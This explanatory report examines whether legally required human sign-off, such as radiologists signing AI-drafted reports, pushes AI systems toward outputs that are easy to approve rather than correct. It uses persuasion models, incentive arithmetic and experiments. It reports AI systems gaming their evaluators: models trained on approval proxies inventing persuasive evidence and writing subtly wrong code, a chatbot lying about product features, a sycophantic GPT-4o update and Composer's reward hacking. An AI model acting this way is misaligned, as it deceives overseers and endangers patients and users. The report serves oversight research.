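# Legally required human sign-off and AI outputs built to be approved

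## What a sign-off rule is and how approval becomes a target

A sign-off rule is a legal requirement that a person approve an output or decision before it takes effect. Radiology provides an everyday example. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how a twelve-hospital health system based in Chicago brought AI into its X-ray reporting. Within seconds of the X-ray, a model drafts a report, which appears in the software where the radiologist would otherwise dictate one from scratch. The draft is only a suggestion until the radiologist looks at the images, keeps or edits it, and finalises the report. Other doctors then use the report to decide on the patient's care.

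In US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, radiologists must sign the reports of their interpretations under a federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition of participation* (2025). Hospital policies set when they must sign. Under the University of Toledo's *Report Signatures* (2023), for instance, a radiologist must sign every radiology report before it leaves the department. The policy's stated purpose is to verify that reports are accurate.

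The approver is the person whose approval the rule requires. The approval rate is the share of AI outputs that the approver accepts, though studies of draft reports usually count only the drafts that pass without changes. Even good work does not reach 100%. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of those written by radiologists.

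Approvability is how likely an output is to be approved, whether or not it is correct. Correctness normally helps, but so do a confident tone, a convenient length and familiar phrasing. The Chicago model's input includes the interpreting radiologist's name, which could allow it to write each draft in the style of the person who will sign it. Such a draft would be more pleasant to approve but no more accurate. A false approval occurs when an approver accepts a wrong output, such as when a radiologist signs a report of healthy lungs for a patient with a collapsed lung.

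### The case for sign-off rules

The most obvious reason to want a person to sign off is that people catch mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of rules that insert people into automated decisions, describes MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for fraud. Without any human involvement, MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer had taken part. After a class action, the state committed itself to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

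The two percentages describe different sets of cases, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers contributed. An error rate of 44% is also terrible, even though the other rate is worse. Still, the episode would be a strange argument for removing the reviewers.

A signature also assigns responsibility. If a report misses a cancer, the patient, the hospital and the court know whose judgement to question. But the person who signs can also take the blame for a fault in the machine, while the machine stays in service. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

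A sign-off rule also gives the person affected by a decision someone to appeal to. European data protection law grants a related right to obtain human intervention in certain automated decisions, although Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law came without guidance on how to judge the quality of that review. Unlike a sign-off rule, that right applies after the decision is made, but both provide a person who can hear an objection and change the result.

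Crootof and colleagues count nine purposes in all, including protecting dignity, giving reasons and slowing things down. They stress that several have nothing to do with accuracy. An approver who never caught an error could still be answerable for the decision and available to the person it affects. The discussion below is about catching errors, probably the purpose most people have in mind when they hear that a doctor has checked a report.

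### A signature or a review

A rule can require a signature, or it can require the signer to have examined the matter. The US radiology rule does some of both, though its text requires only a signature. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, adds in its guidance for hospital inspectors, *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), that the signer must be the practitioner who "reads and evaluates the findings of the study". Inspectors check this by reviewing records. A record will contain the signature but may show little about how carefully anyone looked at the images, so a requirement for review can shrink in practice to a requirement for a signature.

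How much the approver can do also depends on how the work is set up. Chiodo and colleagues use ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a driver and a route planner. Under "trivial monitoring", the planner offers one route and the driver accepts or rejects it. Under "endpoint action", the planner offers several routes and the driver finishes the job by choosing one. Under "involved interaction", the driver answers a series of questions, such as when they must arrive and what they are bringing, and the planner may end up recommending the train. A radiologist who rewrites a draft is also finishing the job, but one with a long queue and an "accept" button is much closer to the driver with one route, whatever the regulation requires.

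A reviewer may have checked a draft carefully, though, even if they changed little of it. In a small study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only an estimated 8.3% of the content of AI drafts across 24 cases, but they reported no significant time savings. They still checked everything because they remained clinically responsible.

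### Three links

Do sign-off rules push AI systems, and the firms that build and use them, toward outputs that are easy to approve rather than correct? For that to happen, three things have to be true:

1. The law makes approval necessary.
2. Someone optimises for approval.
3. Approval can rise without correctness.

Each link can hold or fail separately. If a hospital may act on an unsigned draft, approval might still be valuable, but not because of the law. The rule is just a checkpoint when nobody builds, buys or arranges anything to win approval.

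If approvers reliably rejected wrong outputs and passed right ones, the only way to win more approvals would be to be right more often, and optimising for approval would be exactly what the public should want. It becomes a problem to the extent that approvers cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, or do not take the time to. A rising approval rate does not by itself show whether approvers are catching errors. Stempniak, in *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, quotes researchers who saw radiologists grow more comfortable approving unmodified drafts and who add that this "did not necessarily impact" the accuracy of the final reports.

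### Four routes to optimising for approval

Someone can come to optimise for approval in at least four ways, and only one of them, training on approvals or edits, requires a system that learns.

Training of this kind is related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement step. The developer prompts the model, scores its responses with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals. Users who tried the updated model before launch had seemed to like it, but it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing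 it three days after release. The company thinks the clicks, combined with other changes, probably made the problem worse.

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the developers wanted the measure to capture. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report two examples from Composer, a programming model that the company Cursor retrains on its users' responses as often as every five hours. The developers at first discarded any example in which the model issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thus avoid a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The developers noticed both habits and changed the scoring. In a clinic, a model might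 similarly leave a doubtful finding out of a draft so that the approver has nothing to cross out.

At least one medical company, Knowtex, openly trains on its approvers' corrections. It sells software that drafts notes of patient visits for clinicians to sign. Kang and Zhang (2026), who work for the company, report in *KnowBench* that every correction a clinician makes returns to the system as a training signal, and that the company's benchmark, training signal and product outcome are all "the same quantity". Clinicians kept 97.99% of the generated text over more than a million signed visits, though this is a share of text and so not quite an approval rate in the sense above. Kang and Zhang state that acceptance is not correctness, and they describe a separate audit of sampled notes for factual consistency, but they publish no results from it. They also concede that, without figures they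 have withheld, readers cannot tell how much of the 97.99% is boilerplate that no clinician meant to edit.

Developers can also tune a product to acceptance rates by hand, keeping whichever version people accept more often. GitHub did something like this with Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many suggested characters remain in the finished code. No law requires programmers to sign off on these suggestions, and a short suggestion is not necessarily wrong. The example shows only that a higher acceptance rate doesn't always mean a more useful product, and that a developer can pursue acceptance for ordinary commercial reasons.

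Buyers exert the same pressure when they choose the tool that needs less editing. A hospital that tries two drafting systems will know within weeks which one its doctors correct more, but it may take years to learn which one let more errors through, if it ever does. Kang and Zhang offer their measure for comparing systems across vendors, and if hospitals use it that way, the vendors whose drafts need the fewest corrections will win the contracts. This is an inference from the measure's purpose; *KnowBench* documents no purchase made on that basis. The pressure would apply equally to a vendor whose model never learned from anyone's feedback.

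Finally, the organisation that uses the system can arrange the work so that reviewers are more likely to approve outputs. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, describes a fictional hospital project for readers to criticise. When the project's model is more than 95% confident that a chest X-ray is normal, it drafts a report that the radiologist can accept with one click. The consortium expects to handle up to 40% of reports this way eventually. For these images, the screen shows the confidence score and the draft, but not the highlighted regions it shows for abnormal ones. This would presumably raise the approval rate without any change to the model, because the radiologist has so little to disagree with. A safeguard compares the signed report with the AI's interpretation and flags large discrepancies for a second look, but it will never flag a draft that the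 radiologist accepts with one click, because the two will match.

### Automation bias, and how it differs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In anchoring, a related bias, people agree more readily with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. Experts are also susceptible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, and it warns that approval "degrades into rubber-stamping" when the volume of work is high.

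This is a fault in the approver, and it would exist even if no model had ever been tuned to please anyone. Optimisation for approval shapes the output, and attentive approvers wouldn't remove that problem, because they too judge partly by what the output shows them. In practice, the two problems make each other worse.

A tired approver approves whatever reads fluently, and the log records a success. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a system trained on such logs will drift toward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim and don't prompt scrutiny. Their position paper reports no experiment, so this mechanism still needs to be tested.

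The output also affects the approver. Someone who almost never sees an objectionable draft has less and less reason to look for one, even when the drafts have really improved. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that errors become rarer as accuracy improves, and that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often.

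## The incentives of the AI developer and the approver, worked with numbers

A developer who wants more approvals can make more outputs correct or make the wrong ones harder to notice. Simple arithmetic shows which works better. The calculation is original to this report, and its inputs are invented.

Let c be the share of outputs that are correct. The approver mistakenly rejects a share r of these (the false rejection rate) and accepts the rest, 1 − r. The other outputs, a share 1 − c, are wrong. The approver catches a share d of them (the detection rate) and accepts 1 − d. Adding up what the approver accepts gives the approval rate, A:

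A = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)(1 − d)

When the developer corrects a wrong output, the output's chance of approval rises from 1 − d to 1 − r, a gain of d − r. This difference is the approver's discriminating power, which is how much more often they reject wrong outputs than correct ones. If it is 0.5, the developer gains half an approval, on average, for each error fixed. If it is zero, approval is unrelated to correctness, and the developer gains no approvals by fixing errors.

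The table compares two ways to improve on the same starting point, assuming 1,000 outputs and an approver who never rejects a correct one (r = 0).

| | Correct | Wrong | Wrong and caught | Total approved | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (c = 0.9, d = 0.5) | 900 | 100 | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| More outputs correct (c = 0.95, d = 0.5) | 950 | 50 | 25 | 975 | 25 |
| Errors harder to notice (c = 0.9, d = 0.1) | 900 | 100 | 10 | 990 | 90 |

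A developer who counts only approvals prefers the last row, which has more than three times as many false approvals as the row above it. In the extreme case where wrong outputs look exactly like correct ones, the approver rejects both at the same rate, r, and the approval rate is 1 − r however many outputs are wrong. A system that never makes a mistake would get the same approval rate, so this developer would choose whichever system is cheaper.

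A developer could get a similar result by fixing the errors that approvers report, without disguising anything. Suppose the developer uses the 50 corrections from the starting point to eliminate exactly those errors. The approver now accepts all 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, so the public gets as many errors as before. The model has improved and the approver has less to do, but the detection rate has fallen to zero.

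The false rejection rate, r, is probably well above zero in practice, since readers in the chest X-ray study rejected many reports that radiologists had written. Suppose r is 0.2 in the starting example. Fixing all 100 errors would add only 30 approvals, while a change of style that cut r to 0.1 would add 90. The change of style would help by reducing needless rewording of correct drafts, but a developer who wants more approvals has much more reason to work on style than on errors.

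Two very different systems can have the same approval rate. An approver will accept 950 of 1,000 outputs if 95% are correct and they catch every error, or if only half are correct and they catch one error in ten. The approver lets through 450 errors in the second case and none in the first. The number of errors approved depends on the detection rate, which researchers have tried to measure in experiments on models trained on human ratings.

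### The prosecutor and the judge

A developer can still persuade an approver who knows that it wants approvals and reads every draft with that in mind. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even perfect shrewdness leaves a lot of room for persuasion. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

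Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because most defendants are innocent. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of them. The prosecutor can get the judge to convict more than 30%.

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The judge will convict everyone in a group if at least half the group is guilty, so the prosecutor wants the largest such group, which contains all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The prosecutor therefore designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts these 60 and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

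Nobody has lied, and the judge knows that half of the convicted defendants are innocent. The judge has also gained nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge is still right in 70 cases: 30 of the 60 convictions and all 40 acquittals.

A judge with a higher standard is harder to exploit. Robertson extends the example to a judge who loses more from convicting an innocent person than they gain from a correct verdict. If the loss is twice the gain, the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 75% likely. The prosecutor can then get at most 40 convictions, 10 of them wrong. Robertson also shows that the prosecutor's success depends on knowing precisely how much the judge dislikes a wrongful conviction.

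In sign-off, correct outputs correspond to guilty defendants and approval corresponds to conviction. Suppose that 90% of outputs are correct and that the approver accepts an output only if it is at least 99% likely to be correct. A fully rational approver will then accept at most 909 outputs in 1,000, of which 9 are wrong, so the 99% standard gives strong protection. But if the approver were satisfied with 85%, they would accept all 1,000 without looking, and the developer would have no reason to show them anything that might change their mind.

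### Where the courtroom differs from AI

The judge knows the prosecutor's strategy, and the prosecutor has to stick to it. An approver rarely knows how a model selects what goes into a draft, and the selection can change each time the developer retrains the model. This doesn't necessarily help the developer. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing a rational receiver can never gain more from any other form of communication than from committing to a strategy the receiver knows.

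A sender who can't commit may still do just as well as one who can. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) study a sender who runs tests in private and discloses only the results they like. The receiver doesn't know how many tests there were. If the sender can always run at least one test, can't fake a result and wants the same decision whatever the truth is, they can achieve the full persuasion payoff by making a good result look stronger than the receiver requires. In one example, a buyer will adopt a product only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. If the seller has an even chance of being able to run another test after each one, a favourable result taken at face value must imply an 83% chance that the product is good, because the buyer will allow for failures the seller may have hidden.

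In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender commits to a public test but may also run private ones. If the receiver is uncertain enough about the sender's capacity to run private tests, the receiver's suspicion keeps the sender's payoff below the full amount. A developer whose system generates several drafts and shows only the one most likely to win approval would face similar suspicion if approvers knew about the practice.

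These results all assume that the receiver reasons perfectly about what might be missing. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, distinguish "sophisticated" readers, who consider why an algorithm highlighted some facts and not others, from "naive" readers, who take the highlighted facts at face value. They think real people may be a mixture of the two. Their main model assumes that the designer shares the reader's goals, but they note that a designer with other goals could deceive people by not highlighting the most relevant information. If the judge is naive, a prosecutor who could find one sufficiently damning fact about every defendant could convict all 100, instead of at most 60.

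The courtroom also has only one judge, while a developer may serve hundreds of approvers. Suppose half of all judges convict at a 50% probability of guilt and half at 75%, and the prosecutor can't tell them apart. With an investigation designed for the lenient judges, the prosecutor wins 60 convictions per 100 defendants from them but none from the strict judges, an average of 30. With one designed for the strict judges, the prosecutor wins 40 per 100 from both groups. The prosecutor therefore chooses the second investigation, so the strict judges' standard also protects defendants in the lenient judges' courts, and only 10 of every 100 defendants are innocent people sent to prison.

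A prosecutor who knows each judge can tailor the investigation and win an average of 50 convictions, 20 of them wrong, which is twice as many wrongful convictions as without that knowledge. A drafting model that is told who will sign, like the one in Chicago, could in principle learn to tailor its drafts to the signer in the same way.

The last difference is that the prosecutor's game ends with the verdict. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) points out that standard analyses typically assume the receiver does no further fact-checking. Adding a little fact-checking doesn't necessarily help. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), the receiver has some chance of detecting a lie. The sender responds by lying more, and if the chance of detection is small enough, both sides are exactly as well off as they would be without it.

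An outcome audit, which compares approved outputs with what turned out to be true, could do more because it could cost the developer money. Suppose the developer in the table earns $1 per approval. Making more outputs correct brings in $975, and making errors harder to notice brings in $990. But the second option also produces 65 more false approvals, so an average penalty of about 23 cents per false approval would cancel the extra $15. If the audit finds only one false approval in 100, the penalty for each one it finds has to be about $23. Even an audit that finds few false approvals could change the developer's choice, as long as someone can trace the errors to the developer and make them pay.

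### The cost of looking for rare errors

The detection rate also depends on how carefully the approver checks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into checking an AI's output. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, so a rational worker may stop checking well before catching them all.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox". According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, the more reliable an AI becomes, the more an organisation must pay to keep people checking it carefully.

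Suppose a check costs the approver $2 in time and effort and always catches an error. If one output in 100 is wrong, the approver makes 100 checks, on average, to find one error, which costs $200. A bonus for each caught error must therefore be at least $200 to make checking worthwhile. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus must be at least $2,000.

These bonuses are large but rare, and they average $2 per output in both cases. The employer has to pay much more if it can see whether the final output is correct but not who made it so. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse payments that depend only on the accuracy of the finished work. In the example above, the employer would have to pay $200 for every correct output, including the 99 in 100 that the AI got right by itself. With a smaller reward, the approver would do better to skip the check and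 collect the reward for the outputs the AI got right. For 1,000 outputs, the employer would pay $200,000 for $2,000 worth of checking. With one error in 1,000, the bill would be $2 million.

Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate schemes, including random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, can't avoid the problem if they reward only accuracy, though the required payment may grow more slowly. Their solution is to plant known errors among the outputs. Paying for each caught error also keeps the required payment from growing this way, but someone then has to confirm that the corrections were necessary, or the approver can earn bonuses by changing good drafts.

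The Wharton summary lists three things a rational organisation might do instead: delay adopting better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A sign-off rule formally forbids letting the AI work alone, but a firm can come close to it by keeping the approver and not paying for the time careful checking takes.

A more accurate AI can still lead to better results, even if the approver stops checking. At the starting point in the table, 50 wrong outputs got through. With no checking, 10 would get through if the share of correct outputs rose from 90% to 99%, but 60 would if it rose only to 94%. Whether the public gains depends on how quickly checking declines as accuracy rises.

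### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when they have a better AI. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so each one had a right answer. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

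One group worked without AI. The other three received recommendations that were correct about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and were told which in their instructions. The recruiters first assessed 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 without feedback that counted towards the results. The analysis left out 19 people who failed an attention check. The table gives Dell'Acqua's estimates, which adjust for differences between the recruiters.

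| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The difference in time is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, although they didn't click on significantly more information. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between these two groups could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The group with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but that result is borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

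Popular accounts have made the finding sound stronger. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "no AI at all". Dell'Acqua estimated that those with high-quality AI did about two points better than recruiters without AI, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The recruiters using the 85% AI overrode about a quarter of its recommendations, which also doesn't fit well with the idea that they stopped paying attention. They spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. The AI alone would have beaten them by about 11 points, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation unread. With the 75% AI, the helpful and harmful overrides roughly cancelled out.

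Sign-off rules usually call for qualified people, so the effect of experience matters. Experienced recruiters seemed to benefit more than inexperienced ones from the weaker AI, and less from the perfect AI. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that they were more likely to think for themselves, which is useful only when the AI is wrong often enough.

### Duty, liability and reputation

A careless recruiter in this experiment stood to lose part of a $20 bonus, whereas a doctor who signs a wrong report could harm a patient, face a lawsuit and lose the respect of colleagues. Professionals have these other reasons to check, which is a good reply to the contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues assume that a worker's pay can't fall below zero, so their theorem doesn't cover an approver who has to pay for missed errors. Liability can motivate checking without requiring the employer to pay a very large sum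 for every correct output.

But liability also gives the approver less reason to check as errors become rarer. Suppose that one in 100 missed errors is discovered, and that each discovery costs the approver $100,000. A missed error then costs them $1,000 on average. If one output in 100 is wrong, skipping a check has an expected cost of $10, so a $2 check is worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the expected cost is only $1, and the check is not worthwhile. In this example, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than one output in 500 is wrong. Higher damages would lower that threshold, and insurance would raise it. Reputation works in much the same way, to the extent that it suffers only when someone discovers a mistake.

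Duty is different because it can motivate people to check even when they don't expect an error. A doctor may read every image simply because they consider it part of the job. Clinical responsibility seems to have worked this way for the physicians in the chronic disease study. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no figures to support this.

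Even a conscientious approver can lose the ability to spot errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from dealing with an AI's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. As the AI improves, there are fewer failures to learn from, so people must actively work through a larger share of cases to maintain their skill. If skill grows and fades at equal rates, they must work through about 91% of cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and about 99% when it fails one time in 100. The model assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. If they do learn something, the required share is lower, but it still rises as the AI improves unless a correct output teaches them as much as a failure.

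## Experiments on models trained to win human approval

In the invented example above, a developer won more approvals by making errors harder to notice than by fixing them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether training models for approval also makes their errors harder for real evaluators to notice. They trained two small language models to score well on a stand-in for human judgement, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training without telling them which were which. People approved more of the later outputs, although these were hardly more likely to be correct.

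### Three ways to score an answer

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards, or scores, that the same output can receive. True correctness is what the developer wants, but it is usually too expensive to measure at scale. Human judgement is whether a person with limited time thinks the output is correct. The training proxy is an automatic score that imitates human judgement, and developers use it because training needs far more scores than people can supply. If people are too easily persuaded by confident arguments, the proxy will probably favour those arguments too, and a model can then raise its score by arguing confidently.

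The experiment used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short Python program. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for that problem, an average of 34 tests.

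The researchers hired 35people through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. The researchers had already screened both groups in a trial round, dropping people who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. To reward accuracy, they paid reading evaluators $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

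For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two proxies. One imitated earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers first watched evaluators work and saw that they wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

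The proxy imitated the evaluators well, although it sounds crude. Its correlation with their judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63). Passing two easy tests predicted approval better than true correctness did, since correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators' judgements.

### What the training changed

The table shows results for 250 sampled questions per task. The third column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

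| Task and proxy | Rise in approval rate | Wrong outputs approved | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. In the second, about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training. When exactly half are right, discriminating power is one minus twice the error rate. It therefore fell from roughly 0.18 to 0.04, which made approval almost useless as evidence that an answer was correct.

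The recruiters who worked with a better AI spent less time on each application, but the evaluators in these experiments did worse without reducing their effort. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for most individuals, including nine of the ten programmers, although with so few people the statistical evidence for programming is borderline (p = 0.049).

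The evaluators' written explanations give some idea of what went wrong. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was persuasive. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

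After training, the programming model wrote wrong programs that could pass all three to five tests an evaluator thought of, whereas its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, the evaluator rejected the earlier program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but approved the later one, which passed 26.8%. The later programs were also more tangled, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. These programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. This is similar to how the developer in the previous section fixes exactly the errors that approvers report.

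In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose far less than under the proxies. The training method was the same, so the fault lay in what the proxies rewarded.

The control models were right more often, but their approval rates rose only slightly or even fell. The reading model had learned to pick better answers but had not been rewarded for explaining them well, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A developer comparing the control models with the misleading one by approval rate alone would have kept the misleading one.

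### A dispute about the reading task

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll meant to build on this experiment, but found problems when they examined its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The proxies for the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the passage.

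The model saw only the opening of each passage during training. The critics had GPT-4o check these openings, and it judged that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and in the critics' rerun of the original set-up, it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it.

The critics then fixed the Chatbot Arena version. They gave the full passage to both the model and the proxy, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was deliberate, because human judges often can't read everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the critics seem to be right on this point, because the original paper didn't mention it and presented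 the set-up as standard.

Their rerun doesn't overturn the human results. The evaluators, unlike the proxy, had the passage, and they still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The critics didn't repeat this part of the study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Their criticism also does less to undermine the programming results. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics didn't test a corrected version.

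One of the critics' extra runs is harder to interpret. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but took the full passages away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, and the critics report that reward hacking had disappeared, meaning that accuracy no longer fell as the proxy score rose. But a score that rises without any gain in accuracy is a problem for a sign-off rule even if accuracy doesn't fall.

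The original experiment and the repair fit the previous section's arithmetic rather well. Without the passage, a proxy can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so only persuasiveness raises a model's score. Adding the passage makes correctness raise the score too. Corrections from radiologists who study every image would be more like the repaired proxy, and clicks from radiologists who read only the draft would be more like the broken one.

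### Related evidence

A model can learn to mislead even when it has all the facts. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a shopping chatbot could see a full table of product features and the customer could not. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily, but the real value of the purchases fell until the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When raters learned the outcome of the purchase before giving their rating, satisfaction and real value both rose.

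In the shopping research, a larger language model played the customers and raters during training, so the results are weaker evidence about people than the study by Wen and colleagues. They do answer one objection to that study, because nobody had hidden the truth from the chatbot. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to truth, but it tested models from the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

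In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of existing, openly available models. Some had only their initial training on text, while others also had the further training that turns models into assistants. The further training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources made the assistants invent many more citations, but didn't have this effect on the original three untuned models.

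Naboulsi also built an automatic judge that assessed only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed. It favoured the assistants' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. An approver who likes to see a source for every claim but doesn't look any of them up would tend to favour similar answers.

Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards caused the inventions is "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to invent was strongest, but it wasn't. Models that have learned to follow instructions may supply citations simply because someone asked for them.

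### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, described earlier, is a case from a real product of training on user approval going wrong, but it is unclear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were to blame. OpenAI combined them with other changes, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no test with the ratings removed, so its explanation is an informed guess. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

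Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and so did the trial with users, which relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences. None of the formal launch evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

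User approval was both a training signal for the product and a reason to release it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns about the model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

Training in Wen and colleagues' experiment made successful habits more common, which may have happened without the models representing an evaluator at all. A more capable model might infer what its evaluator wants and act on that, and could then adapt to a new evaluator without retraining.

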